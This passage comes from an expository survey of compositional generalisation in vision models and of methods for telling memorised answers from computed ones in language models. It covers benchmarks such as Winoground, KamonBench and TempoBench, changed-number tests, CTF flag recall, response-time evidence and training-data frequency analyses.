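Soon afterwards, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues released ARO, a larger benchmark that shows one image with a correct caption and a scrambled one. For a picture of a horse eating grass, the wrong caption might be "the grass is eating the horse". Vision-language models often did poorly at this too, but the format allowed a shortcut. A program without access to the picture can reject the wrong caption because grass does not eat horses. In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues showed that text-only models could outperform vision-language models on several benchmarks of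 this type.

The learned expectation in ARO favours the right answer, as it does for the legs of an ordinary dog, so it raises the score. Winoground prevents this shortcut, because a program that doesn't use the images would choose the same caption for both and get one wrong. Low scores on Winoground are still hard to interpret. Anuj Diwan and colleagues (2022) found that many items also required something other than composition, such as spotting a tiny object or understanding an unusual phrase.

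### Degrees of novelty

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six collections of pictures. Each picture's features, such as size, shape and colour, were known, so the researchers could control which combinations were new. An answer counted as correct only if the classifier named every relevant feature correctly.

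Their measure of novelty, *c*, is the smallest number of features that a test picture may share with the most similar training picture. With three features, the levels are:

| *c* | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing |
| 2 | Only the full combination: training has small cubes, blue cubes and small blue things, but no small blue cube |
| 1 | At least one pair: training may have no small cubes at all |
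| 0 | A feature value itself, such as a colour that never appeared |

A system that stores "small cube" as a single chunk can pass at *c* = 2 by adding the colour, but at *c* = 1 it may have no such chunk to reuse. Success at *c* = 2 therefore does not show that a system codes each feature separately.

Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, and none generalised properly to new values. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with *c*. On two of the collections, most models scored close to 100% when *c* was above 1 but did poorly when it was 1. Earlier papers had used different values of *c*, sometimes without making this clear, so two claims of compositional generalisation may be based on tests of very different difficulty.

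Training for up to 240 times more steps did not solve the problem, and models first trained on a large photograph collection generally did worse than those trained from scratch. The network's design made more difference. Camposampiero and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that has a separate subnetwork for each feature. They also proposed a compromise, the Attribute Invariant Network, in which only the first layer and the final classifier are separate for each feature. The table gives accuracy on held-out combinations for four of the collections.

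| Network | Extra weights | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | None | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Attribute Invariant Network | 6% to 16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Separate subnetworks | 300% to 600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

The compromise achieves much of the improvement with a small fraction of the resources. Both special designs require the relevant features to be specified in advance, so they show how to help a network compose, but not how it might learn to do so unaided.

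Even completely separate subnetworks often fail. A subnetwork that names only colours still sees the whole picture, including the shape. If training contains no green stars, a star shape is evidence that the colour is not green, and the subnetwork can learn to use that evidence. Holding out combinations thus creates a false link between features that a learner has to ignore. The design of these networks prevents errors about shape from adjusting the weights specific to colour, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't ensure that the colour answer ignores shape.

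### Falling back on the nearest trained case

Sethi and colleagues tested whether diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, return the nearest trained case when asked for something new. They trained models on a limited range of sizes, positions, angles or numbers of objects and then requested values outside that range, which corresponds to *c* = 0.

In the size test, the models learned to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. They remained fairly accurate up to 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. At every untrained radius except 1 pixel, their circles were closer to the requested size than the nearest trained size was. The models had therefore learned something about size that applied a little beyond the training range, even where their circles were too inaccurate to pass.

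Results for angles were less consistent. The researchers trained a model ten times on arrows at every degree from 45 to 315, changing only the random starting conditions. Four runs generalised to the whole missing range with an average error below 2 degrees, three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three broke down near 0 degrees, the angle furthest from training. The earlier experiment in which arrows snapped to the closest trained direction had used only four angles, so denser training may encourage a more general solution. However, it does not guarantee one, and the training data alone does not show which solution a particular model has learned.

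One result does match the nearest-case prediction. A U-Net, an older network design, scored 11.2% (10/89) on the missing angles. A system that always returned the nearest trained angle would get the same score, because ten of the 89 missing angles are within the permitted error of 5 degrees from a trained angle. But the U-Net was also the best design tested at drawing untrained numbers of objects, scoring 79.6%, so falling back on the nearest case does not seem to be a fixed property of a type of network.

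Sethi and colleagues also asked the models for images that combined one untrained value with familiar values of other features. The familiar features mostly remained accurate, which suggests that the models controlled them separately. However, an untrained position could also make size, angle and shape inaccurate. The models handled new combinations better after training on many combinations with a few examples each than after training on a few combinations with many examples each.

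### Scoring the parts of a family crest

A test can also score each part of a combination separately, so one hard part does not hide success on the others. *KamonBench* (Sproat and Peluchetti, 2026) uses Japanese family crests. Each synthetic crest has a motif, such as a crab, and may have a container, such as a ring. A modifier can, for instance, shrink the motif or arrange three copies of it with their heads together.

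With 3,513 motifs, 36 containers and six modifier values, there are about 770,000 possible crests. The researchers trained models on 16,000 of them, along with pictures of the separate parts. The best, a small vision transformer, described 94.1% of the test crests correctly. It identified every container, 99.4% of modifiers and 94.6% of motifs. The weakest of their three purpose-built models described only 73.2% of whole crests correctly, but was also at least 99% accurate on containers and modifiers.

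Almost all the errors were therefore misidentified motifs, which are not necessarily failures of composition. Each motif appeared in fewer than five training crests on average, and the model had to choose from thousands of motifs. Some may have been hard to recognise in any setting. Comparing results on the standard test with results on held-out pairs gives better evidence about composition.

| Whole crests correct | Standard test | Container and motif held out | Modifier and motif held out | All three held out |
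|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with masks | 82.1% | 71.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| VGG without masks | 73.2% | 57.2% | 33.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.9% | 44.4% | 27.7% | 49.4% |

VGG is an older type of image network. The masks direct it to different regions of the crest in turn, from the outside in. Holding out complete triples had the least effect, as expected from *c*. About 85% of the crests in the standard test were new triples anyway.

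New pairings of modifier and motif were hardest. Shrinking or rotating a crab changes the shape the model has to recognise, while placing it in a different ring leaves it much the same. With so few modifiers, holding out a pair also removes a larger share of the settings in which a motif can appear. The other models lost more than 20 points on this test, but the vision transformer still scored 90.0%, so a loss that large is not inevitable.

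Sproat and Peluchetti also gave 32 people a short tutorial and ten crests to analyse. Two people made no errors, and 44% did at least as well as GPT-5.4, which made three. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten, as many as the weakest participant. When asked to describe 20 crests in full after five examples, GPT-5.4 got one right and Claude got none. That task also requires knowing the names of many obscure motifs, so it is a poor measure of composition. The specially trained models transferred poorly to 114 pictures of real crests.

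### Codes at right angles

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that, under certain conditions, a model must keep its features separate to recombine them. They had earlier proved that adding a code for shape to a code for colour is enough for recombination if the codes are sufficiently independent. The new argument starts from a model that already generalises and works out how it must represent its features.

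The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple linear classifier reads each feature from the list. The argument makes three demands:

- The classifier can represent every combination of features.
- After training on any permitted selection of combinations, it is correct on all the others.
- Its confidence in each answer does not depend on which permitted selection it learned from.

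For features with two values each, and classifiers trained in a standard way, Uselis and colleagues prove two consequences. The code for a picture must be a sum of one part per feature, as in the earlier proof, and changing one feature must move the code at a right angle to the change that any other feature makes. If *u* stands for the part that a feature contributes, the second condition for colour and shape is:

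[*u*(green) − *u*(red)] ⊥ [*u*(star) − *u*(circle)]

Two small codes show why the angle matters. Each is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, but the colour and shape changes are at right angles only in the second.

| | Slanted code | Right-angled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Green circle | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red star | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Green star | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |

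Standard training tends towards the line that leaves the widest gap between red and green examples. Suppose a classifier learns the slanted code from the two circles and the red star. That line is *x* − *y* = 1, with green on the side where *x* − *y* is larger. The green star has *x* − *y* = 2, so the classifier correctly calls it green. If it learns from the two circles and the green star instead, the line is *x* = 1, and the classifier wrongly calls the red star, at *x* = 2, green. With the right-angled code, the line is *x* = 1 in both cases, and every answer is correct.

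With a smaller slant in its code, a model could still name every new combination correctly, and only the classifier's confidence would change. The third demand rules out this smaller slant too, so "requires" is a strong word for the title. Uselis and colleagues call the demand an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work.

The proof also assumes the image code stays fixed while the classifier learns from different selections, whereas developers usually train a vision model once on a single large collection. It covers only which features are present, not which object each belongs to, so a model that meets the conditions could still make binding errors.

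To see how closely real models match the ideal, the researchers examined the CLIP and SigLIP model families, which are trained to match images with captions, and the DINO family, which is trained on images alone. Sums of separate parts accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the models' codes, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Changes to different features had an average similarity of about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.32 for an untrained network, so training seems to bring these changes closer to right angles.

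Models whose codes were closer to a pure sum were better at naming features in unseen combinations. This correlation supports the theory, but stronger models might do better on both measures for some other reason. The combinations were absent from the classifier's training data, but may have been among the underlying model's training images. Accuracy was an average over single features, which is more lenient than scoring whole combinations.

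### Correct facts and wrong decisions

A model that recognises every part must still be able to use the parts together. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour, a type and a list of compatible cards. The models had to select cards that stayed within the budgets and met all the other conditions.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 8,000 cards correctly when they were shown one at a time. On grids of eight cards, it read every fact correctly in 362 of 400 cases but made a valid selection in only 5.8% of those. Larger models did better but still failed most of the time. Gemma 3 27B also read every individually shown card correctly, and it made a valid selection on 19.75% of the eight-card grids.

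Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right 99.75% of the time with two cards, but this is little evidence that it can combine facts, because the task asked for two cards and the only possible answer was to take both. With eight cards, the task asked for three, which gives 56 possible selections. Random guessing would find a single valid selection 1.8% of the time, and the model did slightly better than chance.

When Dai and colleagues supplied the same facts as text, Gemma 3 27B improved only to 33.5%, so misreading the images is not the main explanation. Locating cards from a description was not the main obstacle for most models either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the correct cards on 97.5% of grids when the prompt described them, but on only 12.25% when it had to work out which cards met the conditions.

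The individual conditions may have been hard enough to explain the failures. When only one kind of condition applied, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made a valid selection 95.25% of the time for colours and types, 49.5% for costs and weights, and 29.75% for compatibility. If it met each kind independently at these rates, it would meet all three on 14.0% of grids, close to its actual score of 13.25% when all three applied. The calculation is rough, because dropping conditions also makes more selections valid, but it suggests that the failures can largely be explained without assuming that combining the conditions was itself difficult.

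A route-finding task gave similar results. Four models read every link in a network correctly in isolation. The cheapest route was always three links long, but with 16 links in view the models found it only 13% to 43% of the time. The cards and networks were synthetic, so the models had no usual answer to recall in place of the right one. These errors resemble those on the five-legged dog only in that the models answered wrongly even though they could report the relevant facts, or at least had them available.

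## Detecting recall from answers, errors and effort

A tester who rewords a problem, scrambles a chessboard or edits a picture assumes that substitution leaves some trace in a model's answers. There is a simple argument that it need not:

1. For any finite test, a system that recalls its answers and a system that composes them could answer every item identically.
2. An evaluator sees only the answers.
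3. The evaluator therefore cannot tell which kind of system took the test.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Each is true in a narrow sense, but testers can usually design a test to which it doesn't apply.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that takes the Turing test using only stored conversations. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. Block's version lasts an hour, and the machine's programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

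The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that it is not intelligent, and that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He allowed that Martians who behaved as people do could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows this. Either way, Block's case is about what intelligence is, and the machine only has to be possible in principle. The argument about testing needs systems that work by recall and that someone could build. Nobody could build Block's machine, because if a judge types 100 words and ten words are plausible at each point, the judge's contribution could take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, while the observable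 universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

### How large a table would have to be

Five-digit multiplication is a more realistic example. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, which make 8.1 billion ordered pairs. Each product takes up to 34 bits, so a complete table would take up about 34 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A model could therefore, in principle, pass any test of five-digit multiplication by recall.

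For ten-digit numbers, the number of pairs rises to about 8.1 × 10¹⁹, and the table of products would fill about 680 million terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Even if a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and every token held a different product, the training data would cover only about one pair in 800,000.

These limits expose a gap in the argument. Once a test is fixed, someone can always build a table that passes it. It doesn't follow that one table of feasible size can pass whatever test someone draws up afterwards. If a table covers a share *f* of all possible items and fails on the rest, its chance of answering *n* randomly chosen items correctly is:

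*f*ⁿ

A table that covers 97% of the possible items gets 100 random ones all right less than 5% of the time. A perfect score on 100 random ten-digit multiplications is therefore strong evidence against a table of whole answers, because the table would need to hold nearly all of the 8.1 × 10¹⁹ possible products. The tester must choose the numbers at random, so that the test items can't be predicted, and make sure that the model has no calculator.

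### Rules that cover part of a task

A defender of the argument can reply that a table of whole answers is the wrong rival. A set of partial rules needs far less storage and can do almost as well. For instance, a system could split each ten-digit number into two halves of five digits and use the identity:

(*a* × 10⁵ + *b*) × (*c* × 10⁵ + *d*) = *ac* × 10¹⁰ + (*ad* + *bc*) × 10⁵ + *bd*

A system could multiply ten-digit numbers by splitting each into two five-digit halves, looking up the four products of those halves and adding them. Because a half can begin with zeros, the table needs 10¹⁰ entries, or about 43 gigabytes. This system would pass every test of ten-digit multiplication, although it recalls every product of two halves and composes only when it adds them. As with chess players' chunks, a high score on new items shows that the system combines something, but not how large the stored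 pieces are.

Partial rules can also fail on cases that a random test seldom includes. When two numbers are added, a carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens for about one random pair in ten. A system that lost any carry that had to pass through four or more columns would get about one ten-digit addition in 3,700 wrong. A random test of 100 sums would miss the fault 97% of the time, but a tester who suspected it could expose it with a single sum, such as 4,999,999,999 + 5,000,000,001.

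If the space of possible items is large enough, a system that recalls whole stored answers cannot match one that composes its answers, but a system that relies on stored fragments or shortcuts can still sometimes do so. To rule out fragments and shortcuts, a tester has to guess which ones a system might use and choose items on which they would fail.

### Wrong answers that match a stored one

The premise that an evaluator sees only answers is also weaker than it looks, because a wrong answer contains more information than a mark of "incorrect". For example, a wrong answer to an altered problem may match the correct answer to the original.

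When a model gets an altered problem wrong by giving the original answer, this match is stronger evidence of recall if it would rarely happen by chance. Suppose that a recalling model's wrong answers match the original 90% of the time, while a miscalculating model's match only 3% of the time. Each match then multiplies the odds in favour of recall by 30. In a question with four options, like those about animals with extra legs, a random wrong answer matches the original a third of the time, so a match multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

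Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each model and language, they selected the problems that the model had solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing any reasoning. The model must have recalled these answers, worked them out internally or guessed them. They then compared paraphrasing a problem, which preserves its answer, with changing one number in it, which changes the answer.

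| How the model answers | After a paraphrase | After one number changes |
|---|---|---|
| Works the problem out | Correct | Correct new answer |
| Recalls the answer from the exact wording | May fail | Old answer, or another error |
| Recalls the answer from the general content | Correct | Old answer |

Paraphrasing a problem detects only the most literal kind of memorisation. Changing a number in the problem is a better test, because it distinguishes a model that works out the answer from one that recalls it, whether or not the recall depends on the exact wording.

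Without written reasoning, the largest model correctly answered 76% to 91% of paraphrased problems, depending on the language, and gave the old answer to 27% to 47% of problems with a changed number. When it could reason in writing, it correctly answered 78% to 99% of the paraphrased problems and gave the old answer to 16% to 26% of the changed ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them.

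The share of old answers probably overstates memorisation. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper limit. The models also had ten attempts at each problem, and a match in any attempt apparently counted. A model that gave the old answer by chance in 3% of attempts would give it at least once in ten attempts on 26% of problems.

However, a model that avoids the old answer may have made a different mistake rather than found the new answer. To show that models recompute without writing anything down, a tester would need to know how often they gave the correct new answer. The fall in old answers once the models could write out their steps is more informative, since it suggests that working through the problem often overrode whatever had produced the old answer.

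### Answers without the question

A tester can also remove the information needed to solve a problem and see whether the model answers anyway. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with reverse-engineering challenges from computer security competitions. In each challenge, an AI agent (a model that can run software tools) normally receives a program and has to work out a secret string called a flag. Many solutions are online. The researchers gave the models only the short description of each challenge, without the program or any tools, and asked for the flag.

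Claude Opus 4.7 produced exactly two of the 27 flags (7.4%) from picoCTF, a competition for school students, although nobody could plausibly derive a whole flag from the description. Its answers at least partly matched 25.9% of the flags, meaning that they shared four or more consecutive characters with the real flag. GPT-5 had the same partial match rate and Codex, a coding model, had a rate of 18.5%, but neither produced an exact match. On 61 challenges from NYU-CTF, a harder set, no model produced an exact match and the highest partial match rate was 3.3%.

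The partial matches are much weaker evidence than the exact ones, because a model could guess four characters of a flag from the challenge's description if the flag contains a word related to the challenge's theme. The exact matches reveal only memory of the flag itself. A model might remember the method from a published solution but not the flag, and this test would miss it.

With the programs and tools available, Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges (92.6%). Exact recall of flags could directly account for at most two of those solutions. Even for those two, the test shows only that the model could have recalled the flag, which it may not have done when it had the program.

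Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, then retested three models on the ones they had already solved. The models lost at most five points on picoCTF, but up to 30 on NYU-CTF. If the edits disrupted recall, one would expect the larger drop on picoCTF, because that was the set whose flags the models remembered.

Chance may explain much of the drop. Each model had made only one attempt at each original challenge, and the researchers kept only the successes. If a model has a 75% chance of solving each of several hard challenges, then on a second attempt it will fail, on average, a quarter of those it solved the first time, even if they are unaltered. Easy challenges, which it solves nearly every time, will show almost no drop. Rerunning the unaltered challenges would have measured this effect.

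### Knowing an answer without using it

An experiment on AI agents that do research shows more clearly the difference between having an answer in memory and relying on it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to study circuits, groups of components inside a neural network that carry out a task together. The agent ran experiments on each component and described its role, and the researchers compared these descriptions with published ones.

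The researchers then asked Claude about one of the circuits. Without running any experiments, it listed the components and what each did, so it had memorised at least part of the published finding. The agent's work had shown little sign of this. Claude had not mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and its explanations did not match the published ones perfectly. Original wording and an imperfect score are therefore poor evidence that a model isn't recalling.

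To test whether the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. If the agent ignored the results and recalled the published roles, the scrambling should have made little difference. Its accuracy hardly changed when the proportion of scrambled data was lower, but dropped substantially once it exceeded 70%. They infer that memorisation alone cannot explain the agent's performance.

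That seems right, but the test cannot show how much memory contributed. As the researchers point out, accuracy could have held steady at lower noise levels because the agent recalled the answer or because it could still detect the pattern. The later drop is ambiguous too, because scrambled results might mislead an agent that would have recalled the right answer if it had seen no results.

### Time as a sign of recall

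Response times can show when people have memorised an answer, as well as when they have learned to see a combination as one unit. In alphabet arithmetic, people decide whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true, meaning that C comes two letters after A. Hardly anyone has memorised such sums, so beginners count through the alphabet, and each additional letter takes more time. With practice, this extra time shrinks until A + 5 takes little longer than A + 2. When the same people see new sums, each additional letter slows them down again.

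In one experiment in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp (1991) trained people on 40 alphabet sums, such as A + 2 = C. At first, people took longer to answer when the number added was larger. This slope disappeared with practice but returned when they were given new sums, which indicates that they had memorised the answers to particular sums. If practice had only made them count faster, they should have been faster on the new sums as well.

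*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explains the change as a race between counting and recall. Each time someone solves a problem, memory stores a separate record of it, called an instance. When the problem appears again, the person starts counting while memory searches for the stored instances, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Practice adds instances, so one of them is more likely to come to mind quickly.

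In a simple version, the time to retrieve an instance is exponentially distributed with a mean of eight seconds, so the fastest of *n* independent instances takes 8/*n* seconds on average. If counting takes half a second per letter, A + 5 takes 2.5 seconds and A + 2 takes one second. After four exposures, retrieval averages two seconds, which is faster than counting for A + 5 but slower for A + 2. After 16, it averages half a second, which is faster than counting for both. Retrieval becomes faster than counting on the slowest sums first, so the slope flattens.

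The psychologist Timothy Rickard disputed the idea that calculation and memory race each other. He proposed that people use one or the other on a given problem, not both at once. In two experiments with invented arithmetic, people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Their response times followed a smooth curve, called a power law, while they used one method, but not across the switch. Their learning was highly specific to the problems they had practised. Both accounts predict this, so using response times to detect recall doesn't depend on which account is right.

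Reversing a sum is another way to check for recall. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg in which people practised sums such as D + 3 = G, where the answer is the letter three places after D. People who had practised only a few of these sums were also quick at the same sums in reverse. A stored link between D, 3 and G could help with the reversed sum, but practice at counting forwards would not obviously help someone count backwards.

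### Counting tokens instead of seconds

For language models, token counts can stand in for response times, and they sometimes rose with difficulty in the chess and visual search experiments. To apply the logic of alphabet arithmetic, a tester would use familiar and new problems with varying numbers of steps, and compare how steeply token counts rise with each added step in the two groups. A single low count would be weak evidence, but counts that rose on new problems and stayed level on familiar ones would suggest recall.

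Even then, the comparison with human response times is loose. A model can keep writing long after it has found the answer. Liu and colleagues found that Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model, frequently wrote the correct answer within about the first fifth of its reasoning steps, then continued to reflect on it. A model can also do some of the work without writing it down, since producing each token takes a large amount of internal computation.

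Cutting the reasoning short gives a better measure of how much of it the model needed. Liu and colleagues stopped the models at regular intervals and asked for an immediate answer. With no written reasoning, their largest model solved about 20% of the English school problems on a single attempt. On competition mathematics, correct answers rarely appeared before the model had written them out. The models may be able to do short calculations internally, which would explain this difference, but recall would also explain it, because the school problems are older and more widely copied. An early answer raises the suspicion of recall, but the tester still has to change a number in the problem to check.

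Run time can be a misleading sign of memorised flags in the security challenges. On picoCTF, successful runs took a median of 0.6 minutes and failed ones 4.8. The ratio was similar on NYU-CTF, at 1.9 and 12.2 minutes, although the models recalled almost no flags there. The simplest explanation is that an agent stops when it succeeds and otherwise continues until it gives up or reaches a limit.

Missing steps are also ambiguous evidence of recall. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages and recorded which ones each run reached. Only 6% of successful picoCTF runs included the stage of converting the program into readable instructions, compared with 36% of failed runs. The researchers call such successes shortcuts and connect them with the recalled flags. But they also note that most picoCTF challenges come with source code, and an agent that can read the source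 doesn't need that stage.

### Checking the written reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge the reasoning process itself. They define reasoning as a search in which each intermediate result helps to determine the next step and when to stop. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot search indefinitely before producing one. It can continue for as long as the problem requires by writing intermediate results and reading them back. Nwadike and colleagues therefore regard written steps, including code and records of tool use, as the best available evidence of reasoning.

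The limit on computation is a good reason to expect written steps on long problems. It is a weaker reason to expect them on short ones, which a model may be able to solve within the limit, as the results with no written reasoning suggest.

Nwadike and colleagues rank claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. The weakest claims rest on final answers alone. Publishing the written reasoning adds little unless someone tests it, so the strongest level requires a check of every step. They propose two scores for this. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps in a solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. If every solution has ten steps and exactly one is wrong, the step validity rate is 90% and the verified solution rate is zero.

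These scores can expose a model that reaches the right answer through faulty steps, but not one that has memorised a complete solution, because that model can reproduce every step correctly, as a student can with a proof learned by heart.

Generated problems make that less likely. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks from simple machines with known rules, so a program can check each step. DeepSeek R1 got 96% of steps right when it had to follow a machine's rules forwards, but 32% right when it had to identify which inputs had been necessary for a given result. Its usual mistake was to list inputs that had made no difference. The second task is harder because it requires checking what would have happened if the inputs had been different, so the gap isn't evidence of memorisation. But it does mean that a model that gets every step right may have a narrower ability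 than it appears to.

Even when a model's written steps are correct, they may not be the ones that produced its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which models often kept the same answer after researchers paraphrased their reasoning, cut it short or inserted errors. They accept that written reasoning can justify an answer the model reached in another way. They think researchers should measure and improve the connection between the written reasoning and the process that produced the answer. They also cite work suggesting that some tests underestimate this connection because they require a model to mention everything that influenced it.

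They recommend testing the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer by changing a step that ought to matter. For example, a problem might say that Ann buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs at 20 cents an egg, and ask for the total cost. The model writes that there are 60 eggs, and the tester changes this to 70 before the model continues. If the model relies on what is written, it should now answer 14 dollars. If it still answers 12, it may have recalled the answer, but it may equally have worked it out internally or noticed that 5 × 12 is not 70. The answer alone therefore would not distinguish a model that corrects mistakes from one that ignores its written reasoning.

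Changing the question to 7 boxes of 10 removes the error, so an answer of 12 dollars could no longer be a correction. This turns the test of written reasoning into a test with changed numbers. Written reasoning is more useful for finding where a model went wrong or choosing which step to change than as a description of how the model reached its answer.

### How each test can go wrong

The table compares the tests as ways of detecting recall. A false alarm occurs when a test indicates recall but the model worked out the answer. A miss occurs when the model recalled all or much of the answer but the test does not detect it.

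| Test | What it can show | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items from a very large set | A high score rules out a table of whole answers | A low score may mean only that the items are hard | Large stored pieces, and shortcuts that rarely fail |
| Errors that match the stored answer | The old answer has replaced the required one | Accidental matches, especially with few options or many attempts | Recall that happens to give the right answer |
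| Paraphrased question | Dependence on the exact wording | Unclear rewording, or bad luck on a second attempt | Recall triggered by the general content |
| One changed number | Whether the old answer persists | Edits that leave the correct answer unchanged | A memorised method applied to the new number |
| Question or evidence removed | The answer is available from memory | Guesses from the remaining clues | A remembered method without the answer; whether the model normally uses its memory |
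| Effort as problems get longer | Familiar problems no longer need step-by-step work | Internal calculation that leaves no written trace | Recalled answers followed by long explanations |
| Check of every written step | Whether the written solution is sound | A correct method with a careless slip | A complete solution learned by heart |
| One changed step in the reasoning | Whether the answer depends on that step | A model that notices and corrects the change | A recalled method that uses the changed value |

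## Detecting recall from training data and internal activity

A tester who sees only a model's answers has to infer recall from its mistakes and effort. A tester with access to the training data can also check how often the relevant text appears there. With access to the model's internal activity, the tester can follow an answer as it forms and intervene in the process.

### Counting related phrases

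The cleanest test would be to train a model twice, with and without a particular example, and compare the two versions on that example. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation. Retraining a large language model for every test item would be far too expensive, so Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted text instead.

Distributional memorisation is the rank correlation between the probabilities a model gives to phrases and the probabilities estimated from simple counts in its training text. It equals 1 if both put the phrases in the same order and is close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

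The counts come from what the researchers call a task-gram table. They took short runs of words from test questions and from the correct answers, and kept the pairs with related meanings. They then searched the training data for documents containing both phrases, however far apart:

predicted probability = co-occurrences of the two phrases ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

If "capital of Peru" occurred 1,000 times and "Lima" appeared in the same document in 800 of those cases, the predicted probability of "Lima" would be 0.8.

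Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights, and to its training data, a public text collection called the Pile.

| Task | Correlation with counts | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| Knowledge questions from MMLU | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| Reasoning questions from MMLU | Weaker for three-word phrases, similar for five-word ones | Falls |
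| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that are absent from the data |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | Probabilities move further from the counts |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for reasoning. The trivia result fits this well, but the mathematics result is weak evidence, because the Pythia models got less than 5% of GSM8K right. We can infer little about how a capable model does a task from a lack of correlation in a model that can't do it. They also define distributional generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a model that assigned probabilities at random would appear to generalise very well.

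A separate check estimated how much individual documents had helped the model during training. It compared the direction a document would push the model's weights with the direction that would improve a test answer. Documents containing both phrases had more influence than documents containing only the answer phrase, and in the largest model the influence was greatest for trivia. This is closer to causal evidence, though the check used only 50 documents per test item.

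### Why frequency does not prove recall

Accuracy generally rose on all four tasks as the number of related phrases in the data increased, except in the smallest models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better generalisation from more relevant data would produce the same pattern. A model trained on more text about fractions has had more chances both to memorise particular problems and to learn how fractions work.

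Experimenters can examine recall more closely when they control the training data. *Finding Memo* describes training a model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic questions that used either one name repeatedly or many different names. Accuracy correlated strongly with how often a name had appeared in training, although names have no bearing on the arithmetic. Yet the largest gain, 4.8%, came from training and testing on unique names. A model can therefore show a frequency effect and still learn in a way that carries over to new cases.

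### Scoring one token at a time

A long written solution may mix recalled fragments with real calculation, and a single score for the whole answer would hide this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, therefore scored individual tokens with a method called STIM. At each point in the reasoning, STIM takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely and checks how often each occurs in the training data with three kinds of context:

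- Local context is the text immediately before the token. STIM uses the longest stretch that appears in the training data followed by the token the model wrote.
- Mid-range context consists of the five most influential tokens in the answer so far.
- Long-range context consists of the five most influential tokens in the question.

Each score is the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and these frequencies. A simplified case has four candidates for the next token after "appearing":

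| Candidate | Rank by the model's probability | Rank by frequency after "appearing" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

If *d* is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and *n* is the number of candidates, the correlation is:

1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1) = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8

In one example, the model incorrectly wrote that the fruit "pitanga" appeared 5 times in a list. The score was 0.81 for local context, 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training data, so the model may have continued the phrase instead of counting.

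Li and colleagues analysed a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on four tasks, from school mathematics to capitalising book titles. They used one model to find the first faulty step in each wrong solution and another to mark the wrong tokens in that step. Local context had the highest score for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task and how familiar the items were.

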